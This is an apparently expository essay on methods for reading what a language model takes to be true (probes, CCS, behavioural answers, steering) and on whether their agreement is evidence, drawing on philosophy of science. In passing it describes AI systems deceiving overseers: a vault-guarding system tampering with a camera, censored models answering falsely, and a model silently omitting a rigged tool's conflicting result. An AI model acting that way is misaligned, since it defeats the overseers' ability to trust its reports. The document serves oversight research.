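# Agreement among truth-elicitation methods as evidence that they work

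## Four ways to ask what a model takes to be true

A large language model is a neural network that takes in a text and computes how likely each possible continuation is. It converts the text into long lists of numbers, called activations, which each layer of the network revises until the last one produces the probabilities. The activations contain much information about the world, because stored facts about zoology, for example, help the network predict text about zoology. Latent knowledge is information that a model has encoded and uses, whether or not it appears in the model's answers. An elicitation method is a procedure for judging what a model takes to be true. The four main kinds are training a classifier on statements whose truth is known, searching for a pattern in the activations without using such statements, asking the model directly, and steering, which means altering the activations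 and observing how the output changes.

### Why a model's answer may differ from what it has encoded

Asking a model is the obvious way to find out what it takes to be true, but its answers may be unreliable because training aims at something other than truth. *Discovering Latent Knowledge in Language Models Without Supervision* (Burns, Ye and colleagues, 2022) points out that a model trained to imitate human text may repeat common misconceptions, and that a model trained to produce text people rate highly may make errors the raters cannot detect. Either kind of training can still give the model an internal representation of what is true, because truth is useful for many tasks.

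*Censored LLMs as a Natural Testbed for Secret Knowledge Elicitation* (Casademunt, Cywiński and colleagues, 2026) studies publicly available models from the Chinese Qwen3 family, whose training leads them to censor politically sensitive subjects. These models often give false answers to questions about Falun Gong or the Tiananmen protests, but on some attempts they answer correctly, so they must contain the correct information.

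The gap also appears on facts that nobody has a motive to hide. *Inside-Out* (Gekhman, Ben David and colleagues, 2025) tested three models on about 1,700 questions, such as who wrote a certain book or which company made a certain product. It sampled 1,000 answers to each question and scored every answer in two ways, by the probabilities in the model's output and by a classifier that reads the model's activations. It then paired right answers with wrong ones and measured knowledge as the share of pairs in which the right answer scored higher. By that measure, the classifier found on average 40% more knowledge than the output probabilities did, ranging from 14% for Llama to 57% for Gemma. On 9% of the questions, the classifier ranked the correct answer above every wrong one even though the model had not produced it once in 1,000 attempts.

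### The missing labels

A label is an answer that the experimenter knows is correct, attached to a question or statement. With enough labels, experimenters can easily test an elicitation method by counting how often its verdicts match them. But nobody has labels for the questions where elicitation would be most useful.

Christiano, Cotra and Xu (2021), in *Eliciting latent knowledge*, named the problem and illustrated it with a thought experiment. An AI system guards a diamond in a vault. It chooses actions by predicting what the security camera will show afterwards, and people approve the plans whose predicted pictures look good. Some plans would swap the diamond for a fake or tamper with the camera, and their pictures would look just as good. To predict such a picture, the system has to represent the tampering somewhere, so the owner would like to ask it whether the diamond is still there.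 Training it to answer honestly takes examples with correct answers. People can supply these for plans simple enough to follow from start to finish, but they would often get the answers wrong for complicated plans.

Wen, Ankner and colleagues (2025), in *Unsupervised Elicitation of Language Models*, asked five people to judge which of two blog posts a man had written. They were right about 60% of the time on the test examples and 53.8% of the time on the examples meant for training, while a language model could reach 80%. Labels from these people would have been little better than guesses, which the researchers could tell only because the bloggers had stated their own gender. Canavan, Shrivastava and colleagues (2026), in *Three Concrete Challenges and Two Hopes for the Safety of Unsupervised Elicitation*, consider detecting AI systems that break the law in ways people would not notice, where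 there is no such record to check against. People could keep using an inadequate method there and not find out until it failed catastrophically.

Even on easy questions, experimenters also lack a label for what the model believes. They know that cats are mammals, but not whether the model takes cats to be mammals. Farquhar, Varma and colleagues (2023) point out in *Challenges with unsupervised LLM knowledge discovery* that there is no ground truth for what a model knows, as opposed to what people think they know. In practice, researchers test on questions that the model very probably can answer and use the correct answer as a stand-in for the model's view. When a verdict then comes out wrong, either the method has failed or the model is mistaken, and the experimenter can't tell which from the label. Burns and colleagues add that the model must be able to judge the statement and must actually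 be judging it while it processes the text, or there will be nothing in the activations to find.

### The supervised probe

A supervised probe is a simple classifier trained on activations with labels. The experimenter collects some hundreds or thousands of statements, half of them true and half false, and feeds them to the model one at a time. For each statement the experimenter records the activations at one layer, usually at the last word, where the model has processed the whole text. This gives a list h of several thousand numbers. Logistic regression, a standard statistical method, then looks for a list of weights w of the same length, and a constant b, for which

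p = σ(w·h + b)

is close to 1 for the true statements and close to 0 for the false ones. Here w·h multiplies each activation by its weight and adds up the results, and σ is a function that squeezes any number into the range from 0 to 1. Geometrically, w is a direction in the space of activations, and the probe measures how far along that direction a statement lies. If true and false statements separate along it, it is a truth direction.

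The experimenter applies the finished probe to "Are cats mammals?" by feeding in the question with the answer "Yes" attached and computing p. A value of 0.93, for example, counts as evidence that the model takes the answer to be true. Probe quality is usually measured by AUROC, the chance that the probe scores a random true item above a random false one. A useless probe has an AUROC of 0.5, and a probe with a lower value tends to rank false items above true ones.

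When the questions of interest have no labels, a probe has to be trained on other statements that do. Canavan and colleagues, for example, trained a probe on labelled comparisons of which number is larger and applied it to solutions to mathematical word problems. Researchers hope that a direction found on easy material also works on hard material.

### Contrast-consistent search

Burns and colleagues designed contrast-consistent search (CCS) to work without labels. It relies on the rule that exactly one of a statement and its negation is true. Given a few hundred yes-no questions without their answers, CCS searches for a direction in the model's activations that fits this rule.

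It first turns each question into a contrast pair, the same question answered once with "Yes" and once with "No". For the running example, the pair is "Are cats mammals? Yes" and "Are cats mammals? No". The experimenter feeds both to the model and records the model's activations for each.

The two texts differ in their last word, "Yes" or "No", and in whether they are true. Only the difference in truth is of interest, so the next step tries to remove the difference due to the last word. The experimenter averages the activations of all the "Yes" texts and subtracts that average from each text's activations, then does the same for the "No" texts. After this normalisation, the two groups no longer form separate clusters merely because of their last word.

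The probe itself has the same form as the supervised one. It gives the "Yes" text a score p⁺ and the "No" text a score p⁻, both between 0 and 1. With no labels to fit, the training adjusts the weights to make the following loss as small as possible, averaged over all the pairs:

loss = [p⁺ − (1 − p⁻)]² + [min(p⁺, p⁻)]²

The first term, for consistency, is zero when the two scores add up to one, as the probabilities of a statement and its negation should. A probe that gave 0.5 to everything would satisfy this term, so the second term, for confidence, penalises the smaller of the two scores, which pushes that score towards zero. The confidence term would not be enough on its own either, because a probe that gave 0 to everything would minimise it.

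Suppose the probe gives "Are cats mammals? Yes" a score of 0.9 and the "No" version 0.2. The consistency term is (0.9 − 0.8)², or 0.01, and the confidence term is 0.2², or 0.04, so the loss for this pair is 0.05. The loss would be 0.25 if both scores were 0.5, and 1 if both were 0. To get a verdict, the method averages the two estimates of the probability that the answer is "yes", here 0.9 and 1 − 0.2, which gives 0.85. The argument for CCS depends on the premise that few features other than truth behave this way under negation. Farquhar and colleagues dispute that premise with a proof.

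A simpler method related to CCS uses the same normalised pairs but no loss. For each question, the experimenter subtracts the "No" activations from the "Yes" activations. If truth is the main difference between the two activations in a pair, the result for "Are cats mammals?" should point from false to true, and the result for "Are cats reptiles?" should point the opposite way. Principal component analysis (PCA), a standard technique for finding the direction along which data varies most, should then find the line on which both results lie. The method's answer to each question depends on which side of zero the result falls along that line.

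### Which end is "true"?

CCS and PCA both sort the questions into two groups, but neither can determine on its own which is the "yes" group. For example, a CCS probe that gave the "Yes" text about cats 0.2 and the "No" text 0.9 would have the same loss of 0.05, but would imply that cats are not mammals. More generally, reversing the signs of w and b turns every score p into 1 − p. This leaves the consistency term unchanged, and it also leaves the confidence term unchanged whenever the two scores add up to one, as training encourages them to.

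Published evaluations use labels to choose the sign. Burns and colleagues compute the accuracy of CCS on a test set under both signs and keep the higher figure, and Canavan and colleagues choose the sign that gives the higher AUROC. This helps only a little, since the labels decide one choice between two options for the whole test set, but it means that reported accuracies cannot fall below 50%. Random guesses on 400 questions, a typical test set size in the original experiments, would score about 52% on average under this rule.

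Burns and colleagues also sketch a way to tell without labels which group is true and which is false. If "Cats are mammals" and "Cats are reptiles" fall in different groups, one is true and the other false, so "Cats are both mammals and reptiles" must be false. The group that contains this combined statement is the false one. This works only if the model handles the word "and" properly, and the published accuracies do not depend on this method.

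The sign matters for any argument from agreement. An experimenter without labels might choose the sign that makes CCS agree best with the model's own answers. Agreement would then be at least 50% whatever CCS had found, and part of it would result from that choice.

### The behavioural answer

To get a behavioural answer, the experimenter asks the model a question, such as "Are cats mammals?", and either reads its free-form reply or compares the probabilities it gives to "Yes" and "No" as the next word. A third version is to put both the question and a proposed answer in the prompt and measure how likely the model is to judge that answer "True". Gekhman and colleagues use this version alongside the probability of the answer itself. None of the three requires labels or access to the model's activations.

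Models sometimes favour one word regardless of the question. Burns and colleagues correct for this by moving the cut-off until half of the answers are "yes", which raised accuracy by about 5 percentage points. The correction assumes that half of the correct answers are "yes". That held for their test sets, which they had balanced, but an experimenter without labels could not check it. Averaged over ten datasets and five models, the corrected answers were 67.2% accurate. CCS reached 71.2% and the PCA method 70.1%, each with its sign chosen as described above. A supervised probe with labels from the same datasets reached 83.7%, which the researchers treat as an upper limit for the unlabelled methods.

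### Steering

Steering takes a direction and uses it to change the model's computation. The experimenter runs the model on a prompt, adds a multiple of the direction to the activations at one layer, and lets the remaining layers carry on from there. In the version that Sadeghi and Becker (2026), in *Do Probing and Steering Favor the Same Directions*, use, the activations h become

h + a‖h‖w

where w is the direction, ‖h‖ is the length of h, and a sets the strength of the push. The result is a change in the output, for instance in how probable the model makes a given answer. A hard enough push along any direction will disrupt a model, so Sadeghi and Becker also measure how much the push alters the model's predictions on unrelated sentences, and they compare directions only at equal levels of this side effect.

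Steering primarily tests a direction. If pushing a model's activations along a supposed truth direction changes its answers, then its output depends on its activations along that direction. This alone does not show whether the model takes a particular claim, such as that cats are mammals, to be true.

One way to get such a verdict is to steer the model towards honesty and take its answer at face value. Casademunt and colleagues do this with a direction they compute by subtracting the average activations under instructions to deceive from the average under instructions to be honest. The other way is to check whether steering towards truth raises or lowers the probability of an answer. Suppose the model gives "Yes" a probability of 0.6 for "Are cats mammals?", and steering raises it to 0.8. The verdict is then "yes". The same steering should lower the probability of "Yes" for "Are cats reptiles?".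 If it raises both, the direction may simply favour the word "Yes". Both methods need a direction first, and it often comes from the same data as a probe.

### Agreement on items and agreement on directions

Researchers who report that two methods agree may mean that the methods give the same verdicts on the same questions, or that they find the same direction in the activations. They measure the first kind of agreement by counting matching verdicts. They usually measure the second by the cosine of the angle between the two directions, which is 1 if the directions coincide, 0 if they are perpendicular and −1 if they are opposite.

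Agreement between probes on direction does not guarantee agreement on classifications, or the reverse. Two probes with the same direction but different cut-offs will disagree on borderline items. With several thousand dimensions, quite different directions can also sort a few hundred items identically. In *The Truth Was Never Gone*, Jayabahu (2026) fitted two probes to one model using different prompts. Both correctly classified every held-out item of the kind they were trained on, but they ranked items of another kind differently, so their directions must have differed.

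A behavioural answer has no associated direction in the model's activations, so other methods can agree with it only on individual items. Steering is mostly useful for comparing directions, and even that comparison needs care, because the best direction for reading a property may not be the best one for changing it. Someone who wants to know whether a model takes a particular claim to be true needs agreement on items. Agreement on directions helps indirectly, because it gives a reason to expect that two probes will also produce the same results on questions where nobody has compared them.

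Researchers already rely on agreement between methods as evidence. *Natural Language Autoencoders Produce Unsupervised Explanations of LLM Activations* (Fraser-Taliente, Kantamneni et al., 2026) describes a test from the pre-release audit of Anthropic's model Claude Opus 4.6. The auditors gave the model a sum whose answer was 491 and a calculating tool rigged to return 492. The model reported 491 and did not mention the conflict. A method that translates activations into English suggested that the model had worked out the answer before it used the tool, and a separate technique for tracing the internal causes of an output pointed to the same explanation. The paper states that a model's underlying beliefs are unobservable, so the researchers could not check such readings directly and looked for corroboration from other methods.

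Suppose nobody can check the answer to a question, and a supervised probe, CCS, the model's own answer and steering all indicate "yes". All four methods draw on the same network, and some may also share training data or a direction. How much more confident should their agreement make us that the model takes "yes" to be true?

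## The argument from agreement and what it is worth in numbers

People who trust several methods because they agree are relying on the idea that the agreement would otherwise be a strange coincidence. Their argument has three premises:

1. Each method gives the correct verdict more often than chance would.
2. The methods' errors are conditionally independent. That is, for anyone who already knows the correct answer, learning that one method got it wrong does not change the probability that another did.
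3. Nothing but the correct answer would make the methods agree.

If all three hold, a verdict the methods agree on is more likely to be correct than a verdict from any one of them. Here, a verdict is correct if it matches what the model takes to be true, though the examples below use the true answer about the world as a stand-in.

Hudson (2026), in *Convergence Arguments in the Philosophy of Science*, writes the second premise in symbols. Let A be a claim, and let Aᵢ and Aⱼ be the events that procedures i and j report it. The premise is that P(Aⱼ | Aᵢ and A) = P(Aⱼ | A), and that the same equation holds with "not A" in place of "A". The reports can still be correlated. Two good thermometers give similar readings because they measure the same temperature, and the premise requires only that the temperature explain all of the similarity.

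The third premise rules out the case where the methods all track a rival feature, meaning some property other than truth. It overlaps with the second premise because methods that track the same rival feature don't make independent errors. For example, if all the methods track the opinions of a character in the text, they will tend to be wrong together whenever the character is wrong. Errors can also be related in less serious ways, such as when every method does badly on obscure questions. A shared failure occurs when several methods are wrong together for a common reason.

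### Arguments from coincidence in science

Scientists have long argued this way about things they cannot inspect directly. In *Microscopes*, a chapter of the 1983 book *Representing and Intervening*, Hacking discusses the philosopher Bas van Fraassen's view that people do not really see through a microscope. A traveller could go to Jupiter and check what a telescope shows of its moons, but nobody can shrink to the size of a paramecium to check a microscope. Microscopists are therefore in much the same position as experimenters without labels. According to Stegenga's *Robustness, Discordance, and Relevance* (2009), Hacking answered that observing a cellular structure with different types of microscope gives more reason to believe that the structure is real.

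The standard example is the physicist Jean Perrin's case for the existence of atoms. Avogadro's number is the number of molecules in a standard quantity of a substance, about 6 × 10²³. Experiments on Brownian motion, radioactive decay, X-ray diffraction, the radiation of hot bodies and electrochemistry all give about the same value. The philosopher Wesley Salmon argued that the existence of molecules is the common cause of this agreement. Stegenga, who is generally critical of such arguments, accepts that Perrin's was convincing.

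Part of its strength came from the number of values the experiments could have given. Salmon made a similar point about witnesses to a crime, which Hudson develops into a case where ten witnesses report the same licence plate. A plate with six random letters and digits can take more than two billion forms, so even unreliable witnesses would hardly ever agree by luck. An elicitation method usually has only two possible verdicts. Three coin flips all match a quarter of the time, so agreement among three methods on one yes-no question is not much of a coincidence in itself. The argument's strength has to come from the accuracy of the methods instead.

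Experiments with language models show that the value of agreement depends on the range of possible answers. In *LLMs as a Jury*, Liu (2026) had models from several developers each solve the same problems once. In competition mathematics, the models' wrong answers usually differed, so agreement was a good sign that an answer was right. The models all gave the same wrong answer on none of the 60 problems from the AIME (an American mathematics competition), on 3% of the graduate-level science questions in GPQA, and on 14.3% of the questions in MMLU-Pro (a test of broad knowledge). Liu attributes the last figure to the format, because wrong answers often coincide when models choose from ten listed options. No measure of agreement can detect an error that all the models share. A yes-no question has only one wrong answer, so all the methods that get it wrong agree with each other.

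Agreement between different techniques has also misled scientists. Stegenga cites a historical study by Nicolas Rasmussen, in which several ways of preparing samples for electron microscopy all showed a structure that biologists now regard as an artefact of the preparation. Other philosophers dispute Rasmussen's reading of the episode. Hudson makes the same point with an invented case in which the driver can change the characters on the car's licence plate. The witnesses all report the same false number because each has read the plate accurately. Methods that accurately read a character's opinion from a model's activations could likewise agree on a false answer.

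### What unanimity is worth when errors are independent

A likelihood ratio measures the strength of evidence. It is the probability of an observation if a hypothesis is true, divided by its probability if the hypothesis is false. Multiplying the odds of the hypothesis before the observation by this ratio gives the odds after it.

Suppose three methods are each right 80% of the time, on true and false statements alike, and their errors are conditionally independent given whether the statement is true. If a statement is true, all three will label it true with probability 0.8³, or 0.512. If it is false, all three will label it true with probability 0.2³, or 0.008. The likelihood ratio is 0.512/0.008, or 64. When all three label a statement true, someone who gave it a 50% chance of being true should now give it 98%, and someone who gave it 10% should now give it 88%.

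Each additional method multiplies the ratio by 4, so five unanimous methods would give 1,024 and ten would give more than a million. By this calculation, an experimenter could reach any level of confidence by collecting enough mediocre methods.

### What it is worth when the methods may fail together

Now suppose that there is a 10% chance that all the methods copy a rival feature which is unrelated to truth and says "true" half the time. There is a 90% chance that they work as before. For n methods that all say "true", the likelihood ratio becomes

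(0.9 × 0.8ⁿ + 0.1 × 0.5) / (0.9 × 0.2ⁿ + 0.1 × 0.5)

For three methods, the top line is 0.511 and the bottom line is 0.057, so the ratio is 8.9 instead of 64. Someone who initially gave the statement a 10% chance of being true would now give it about 50%, not 88%.

| Methods, all saying "true" | Likelihood ratio, independent errors | Likelihood ratio, 10% chance of copying | Chance that they are copying, given unanimity |
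|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 4 | 3.3 | 10% |
| 2 | 16 | 7.3 | 14% |
| 3 | 64 | 8.9 | 18% |
| 4 | 256 | 8.1 | 21% |
| 5 | 1,024 | 6.9 | 25% |
| 10 | 1,048,576 | 2.9 | 51% |

The last column assumes that the statement was as likely to be true as false at the start.

The ratio rises at first because a second and third method make it much less likely that working methods have all made a mistake. That probability is soon negligible, and almost all the remaining risk comes from copying, which adding methods does not reduce. The denominator therefore stays close to 0.05. The numerator keeps falling, because methods that are right 80% of the time rarely all agree when there are many of them. Ten such methods would all recognise a true statement only 11% of the time, whereas ten copies of one feature always agree. Unanimity among ten methods is therefore a sign of copying, and copied verdicts carry no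 information about the statement. With still more methods the ratio approaches 1, which means their agreement provides almost no evidence.

The fall depends on the assumption that failing methods agree more than working ones do. Suppose instead that failing methods each match the rival feature only 80% of the time, with independent errors. Unanimity is then equally likely whether the methods are following truth or the rival, and the ratio rises from 14.7 for three methods to 19.0 for ten. Adding more methods can't raise it above 19, which is also the ratio for perfectly accurate methods with the same 10% chance of following the rival. With a 1% chance of failure the limit would be 199, so reducing the risk of a shared failure raises the ratio more than adding methods does.

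### Evidence that is too good to be true

Gunn, Chapeau-Blondeau and colleagues (2016), in *Too good to be true*, worked out the same effect for police line-ups. Based on eyewitness experiments, they assumed that a witness picks out a guilty suspect 52% of the time and an innocent one about 13% of the time. They also assumed that 1% of line-ups are biased, for instance because the suspect stands out, and that witnesses at a biased line-up pick the suspect 90% of the time whether or not he is guilty. Starting from even odds, the probability of guilt is highest after three unanimous witnesses and never reaches 95%. If only one line-up in 10,000 is biased, the probability is highest after five unanimous witnesses, and ten are weaker evidence of guilt than three.

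Gunn and colleagues connect this to a rule of the Sanhedrin, the ancient Jewish court, which tried ordinary capital cases with 23 judges and acquitted the defendant if all of them voted to convict. The Talmud gives a different reason for the rule, that the court must postpone sentence in the hope of finding new points for the defence. But under the researchers' assumptions the rule makes wrongful convictions less likely, because unanimity among so many fallible judges suggests that the proceedings were biased.

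With elicitation methods, too, agreement among three out of four can be stronger evidence than agreement among all four. If the methods either work independently or all copy the rival feature exactly, one dissenting verdict proves that they are not copying. The likelihood ratio is then 16 when three of the four methods give the verdict "true", about twice the 8.1 when all four do. The advantage shrinks when copying is imperfect. If each method departs from the rival feature 5% of the time, the ratios are 11.9 for three out of four and 9.7 for all four.

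Confidence can also level off as evidence accumulates, instead of falling. Gunn and colleagues give the example of a computer program that tests whether a number is prime. Each round of the test accepts a composite number at most a quarter of the time, so 64 rounds should reduce the risk of error to 2⁻¹²⁸. But a cosmic ray could alter the program in memory so that it accepts every number. The probability of this happening in a month is about 2.6 × 10⁻¹³, and no number of rounds can bring the total risk below that. Confidence doesn't fall in this case because a working test always accepts a prime, and a user would therefore expect a long run of acceptances.

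In some philosophical models, a long series of consistent reports from one instrument never looks suspicious. *Varieties of Error and Varieties of Evidence in Scientific Inference* (Osimani and Landes, 2021) examines an influential model of this kind by Luc Bovens and Stephan Hartmann, in which an instrument is either perfectly reliable or completely random. Osimani and Landes give reliable instruments some random error and unreliable ones a systematic bias, and argue that suspicion fails to arise in the earlier model because it lacks both. Elicitation methods plausibly have both kinds of error, since even a good probe misclassifies some statements and a bad one may consistently track a feature other than truth.

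The result also depends on how often the rival feature is right, and a feature such as common human belief is right more often than not. If the rival in the table were right 70% of the time, three unanimous methods would give a ratio of 14.3 instead of 8.9. As more methods agreed, the ratio would settle at 2.3, the same ratio the rival feature would give alone. But experimenters want elicitation methods mainly for questions where common belief may be wrong, and its general accuracy is a poor guide to its accuracy on those questions.

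### How often errors coincide in practice

The 10% in these examples is only an illustration. Some evidence about how common shared errors are comes from language models that researchers use as judges, to decide which of two responses is better. Hossain, Yousefi and Lim (2026), in *Agreement Overstates Evidence*, compared the verdicts of ten such judges, five small open models with two styles of prompt each, on 1,133 pairs of responses with known correct answers. The average correlation ρ between two judges' errors was 0.21. They converted this into an effective number of independent judges with the formula

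n / (1 + (n − 1)ρ)

which gives about 3.5 for their ten. At the same correlation, even an unlimited number of judges would amount to fewer than five. The formula describes how uncertain the judges' average error rate is, and Hossain and colleagues warn that it does not predict how often a majority vote will be right.

More accurate judges shared more of their errors. GPT-5.6-sol, Claude Opus 5 and Grok 4.5 come from three different companies, and each was right 91% to 93% of the time. The correlation between their errors averaged 0.56, and they were all wrong together 7.7 times as often as independent judges would be. By the formula, the three count as 1.4 independent judges. On the same set of questions, strong judges from different companies shared about as much error as strong judges from one company. The correlation between the errors of a strong judge and a weak one was only 0.07, and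 adding five weak judges to six strong ones doubled the effective number of judges from 1.9 to 3.8. However, a majority of GPT, Claude and Grok was right more often than a majority of the mixed group.

These judges were at least separate networks, whereas the elicitation methods all depend on the same one. The figures for judges don't carry over directly, because reading activations and asking for an opinion may fail for different reasons. But if models from competing companies are so far from independent, it would be unwise to assume that several ways of reading one model are independent.

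### Support for a verdict and support for a method

Agreement on one question may be evidence about that question without being evidence that the methods work. In the table's example, when three methods all return "true", the probability that the statement is true rises from 50% to 90%, but the probability that the methods are copying a rival feature also rises, from 10% to 18%. Someone who sees the three agree should therefore become more confident in the verdict but less confident in the methods. The probability of copying rises because three independent methods with 80% accuracy all agree on only 52% of questions, while methods that copy the same feature agree on all of them.

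Agreement over many questions is better evidence about the methods, since methods that track a rival feature on one question probably track it on the others too. Two independent methods with 80% accuracy should agree on only 68% of yes-or-no questions, so three methods that give identical verdicts on a hundred such questions are very unlikely to be independent and 80% accurate.

Experimenters who know how accurate two methods are and how often they agree can work out how often both are wrong. For given accuracies, more agreement means more shared errors. Burns and colleagues found average accuracies of 71.2% for CCS and 70.1% for the PCA method. If the methods had those accuracies on a set of questions and their errors were independent, they would agree on about 59% of the questions and both be wrong on 9%. If they agreed on 90% instead, they would both be wrong on 24%.

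A lower rate of agreement does not show that the methods track truth. Three methods that each match a character's opinion 80% of the time, with independent errors, will also be unanimous on 52% of questions. Counting agreements can expose exact copying, but it cannot distinguish methods that track truth imperfectly from methods that track something else equally imperfectly.

### Estimating accuracy without labels

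If the methods' errors are independent, we can calculate each method's accuracy from agreement rates alone, without knowing any of the correct answers. *Maximum Likelihood Estimation of Observer Error‐Rates Using the EM Algorithm* (Dawid and Skene, 1979) introduced an approach of this kind for medical records, where observers may record a patient's response wrongly and the true response is unavailable.

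Platanios, Blum and Mitchell (2014), in *Estimating Accuracy from Unlabeled Data*, give a simple version for yes-no questions. Let pᵢ be the accuracy of method i, and let aᵢⱼ be the share of questions on which methods i and j agree. Two methods agree when both are right or both are wrong, so with independent errors

aᵢⱼ = pᵢpⱼ + (1 − pᵢ)(1 − pⱼ)

which rearranges to

2aᵢⱼ − 1 = (2pᵢ − 1)(2pⱼ − 1)

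The quantity 2p − 1 is 0 for a method with chance accuracy and 1 for a perfect one. One pair of methods gives one equation with two unknown accuracies, which is not enough to solve for either. Three methods form three pairs, which give three equations for three unknown accuracies.

Suppose that methods 1 and 2 agree on 74% of questions, methods 1 and 3 on 66%, and methods 2 and 3 on 62%. The left-hand sides of the equations are 0.48, 0.32 and 0.24. Multiplying the two that involve method 1 and dividing by the third gives (2p₁ − 1)² = 0.48 × 0.32 / 0.24 = 0.64, so 2p₁ − 1 is 0.8 and p₁ is 0.9. The other equations give accuracies of 0.8 for method 2 and 0.7 for method 3.

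The square root could also have been −0.8, which would make the accuracies 0.1, 0.2 and 0.3. Three methods that are usually wrong can agree exactly as often as three that are usually right. The same ambiguity prevents CCS from determining which of its two groups is the "yes" group. Platanios and colleagues resolve it by assuming that every method beats chance. That assumption is the first premise of the argument from agreement, so the calculation can't be used to support that premise.

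Platanios and colleagues tested the equation on classifiers from a system that learns facts from web pages. Each classifier judged whether a phrase names a certain kind of thing, such as a river or a food. Using three classifiers and no labels, they estimated each one's error rate with an average error of 2.8 percentage points, though some estimates fell outside the possible range. The system's developers had tried to make the classifiers' errors independent, but the rate at which two classifiers were wrong together differed from the rate independence predicts by about eight times that predicted rate, on average. The researchers then stopped assuming independence. Three classifiers give four agreement rates, counting the rate at which all three agree, but seven unknown error rates, so many solutions fit. They chose the solution with the least dependence between errors. With four classifiers,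 this reduced the average error of the estimates to 0.5 points.

That is an impressive result for a method without labels, but the setting made it easier. The developers had built each classifier to recognise a particular category, so it was reasonable to assume that the category was what the classifiers had in common. The equivalent assumption about CCS is in doubt.

A shared preference for one answer can also distort the simple equation's estimates. Suppose three methods ignore the question and say "true" 90% of the time at random. Each pair will agree on 82% of questions, and the equation will give an accuracy of 90% for every method, even if half the statements are false and the methods are right only half the time. *Estimating the Accuracies of Multiple Classifiers Without Labeled Data* (Jaffe, Nadler and Kluger, 2014) avoids this by using covariances, which subtract the agreement that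 such a preference would produce by itself. Its approach can also estimate each method's accuracy on true and false statements separately. It still requires that errors be conditionally independent and that more than half of the methods be better than chance.

### The same agreement rates without any truth

A rival feature can make the calculation fail even when the methods have no preference for either answer. Suppose the three methods track the opinion of a character in the text, and this opinion is unrelated to truth. The methods match it on 90%, 80% and 70% of questions, and their departures from it are independent. The pairs of methods will again agree on 74%, 66% and 62% of questions, and the equations will again give 0.9, 0.8 and 0.7. But these numbers now measure how well each method matches the character's opinion, while each method is right about the facts half the time.

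The second premise fails badly in this case when the methods are scored against the truth. Two methods with 50% accuracy and independent errors would agree on half of the questions, not on 74%. An experimenter with labels would notice this at once, but one without labels could not. If half the statements are true and the character calls half of them true, every combination of verdicts from the three methods is exactly as common as it would be if the methods tracked the truth. Neither more questions nor a more sophisticated analysis of the same verdicts would help.

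A rival that is usually right may be harder to detect. Suppose the methods track common human belief with the same 90%, 80% and 70% fidelity, and common belief is right on 90% of the questions. The methods are then 82%, 74% and 66% accurate, so the equations overestimate their accuracy by only 4 to 8 points, and a check against labels on ordinary questions might look reassuring. But on the questions where common belief is mistaken, the methods are right only 10%, 20% and 30% of the time.

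Anthropologists use similar mathematics for a purpose to which this objection doesn't apply. *Culture as Consensus* (Romney, Weller and Batchelder, 1986) uses only people's answers to estimate both how much each person knows about a cultural subject and what the correct answers are, where "correct" means whatever the culture holds. *Food Salience and the Nutrition Transition in Kiribati* applies this method to food. It first tests whether one common factor explains most of the agreement between respondents, and if so, takes this as evidence of a shared cultural model. A similar test could show that elicitation methods have one main thing in common, but not whether that thing was truth, human belief or a character's opinion.

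A later machine learning paper, also called *Estimating Accuracy from Unlabeled Data* (Platanios, Poon and colleagues, 2017), uses logical constraints between questions as information beyond the agreement rates. If no animal can be both a fish and a bird, classifiers that call the same animal both must have made at least one error. This exposes rivals that are logically inconsistent, but the opinions of a character in a story can be false and still consistent.

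*CARE* (Zhao, Shin and colleagues, 2026) allows for rival features. It models the scores of several language-model judges as depending on both true quality and other shared influences, such as a bias toward long answers. Under certain assumptions, the method can separate these factors without labels, and it reduced errors by up to 26.8% across 12 benchmarks. For continuous scores, it by default takes quality to be the factor that explains the most agreement, on the assumption that quality influences the judges more strongly than anything else does. Where that may be false, the paper suggests alternatives, including the use of a small set of examples rated by people. For questions that people cannot answer, such ratings would have to come from easier questions, where truth and the rival features may coincide.

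## What independence would have to mean

The argument from agreement assumes that the methods' errors are conditionally independent. Experimenters cannot check this without labels, but they might infer it from differences in how the methods work. For example, a probe reads activations and a behavioural answer consists of words, so the two seem likely to fail for different reasons. Philosophers of science have studied when this inference is sound, and they disagree about what kind of independence methods need for their agreement to count as evidence.

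### Different techniques and independent errors

Stegenga and Menon (2017), in *Robustness and Independent Evidence*, separate two kinds of independence that people often treat as one. Two lines of evidence have ontic independence if they rely on different materials, assumptions or theories. Hacking had this in mind when he described different types of microscope as "essentially unrelated chunks of physics". Two lines of evidence have conditional probabilistic independence if each supports the hypothesis by itself and their errors are conditionally independent. These conditions are the first two premises of the argument from agreement, and when both hold, the two lines together always support the hypothesis more than either does alone.

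Ontic independence is a relation between techniques, whereas conditional independence also depends on the hypothesis. For example, a probe and a behavioural answer might make unrelated errors about rivers but the same errors about popular misconceptions.

Techniques often have less ontic independence than they seem to. In 1944 Avery, MacLeod and McCarty published six lines of evidence that DNA is the substance that can turn one type of bacterium into another, including analyses of its chemical composition, molecular weight and absorption of ultraviolet light. Critics pointed out that all six analyses used samples purified in the same way. Those samples might have contained some protein, and the chemical tests of the time could miss as much as 5%. The conclusion was correct, but the agreement among the six analyses could not rule out protein as the cause.

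Activations can be a bottleneck of the same kind. If a supervised probe, CCS and PCA all use activations from one layer, recorded with one style of prompt, anything wrong with those recordings affects all three. Some shared assumptions are harmless. Stegenga and Menon give the example of two instruments that both rely on wave optics, which nobody seriously doubts. Probes, CCS and steering all assume that a model represents truth as a single direction, which is much less certain.

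Even techniques with nothing in common can fail the statistical condition. Stegenga and Menon imagine a murder case in which half the suspects come from La Jolla. The murderer left a blond hair and some type A blood. Among the La Jolla suspects, 60% have blond hair and 60% have type A blood, compared with 40% and 40% of the other suspects. Each clue alone raises the probability that the murderer is from La Jolla from 50% to 60%. But only 20% of the La Jolla suspects have both features, compared with 40% of the others, so the two clues together lower the probability to 33%. This happens even though examining a hair and typing blood are quite different procedures and neither went wrong.

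Elicitation methods could show the same pattern. Suppose that half the statements in a test are true, and that 40% of the false ones are popular misconceptions and the rest are obvious errors. A probe and the model's answers both classify the misconceptions as true and the obvious errors as false. Both methods classify 20% of the true statements as true, only the probe classifies another 40% as true, and only the answers classify the remaining 40% as true. Each method is then right 60% of the time, but a statement that both classify as true is probably false. Stegenga and Menon don't suggest that such reversals are common, but ruling them out requires knowing how the errors are distributed, which they consider demanding even in ordinary science.

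Agreement between different techniques does sometimes justify confidence. Harris (2021), in *The epistemic value of independent lies*, gives the example of several bathroom scales from different manufacturers that all show 300 pounds. Believing them would be reasonable, because we have no reason to think they share a fault and we know how a person's weight causes a scale's reading. If the scales might share a fault, their agreement would show only that the readings were not due to chance. Elicitation methods, by contrast, may well share a fault. A probe also responds to whatever separated its training statements, and nobody has established a process by which what a model takes to be true causes the probe's output.

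### Is varied evidence better?

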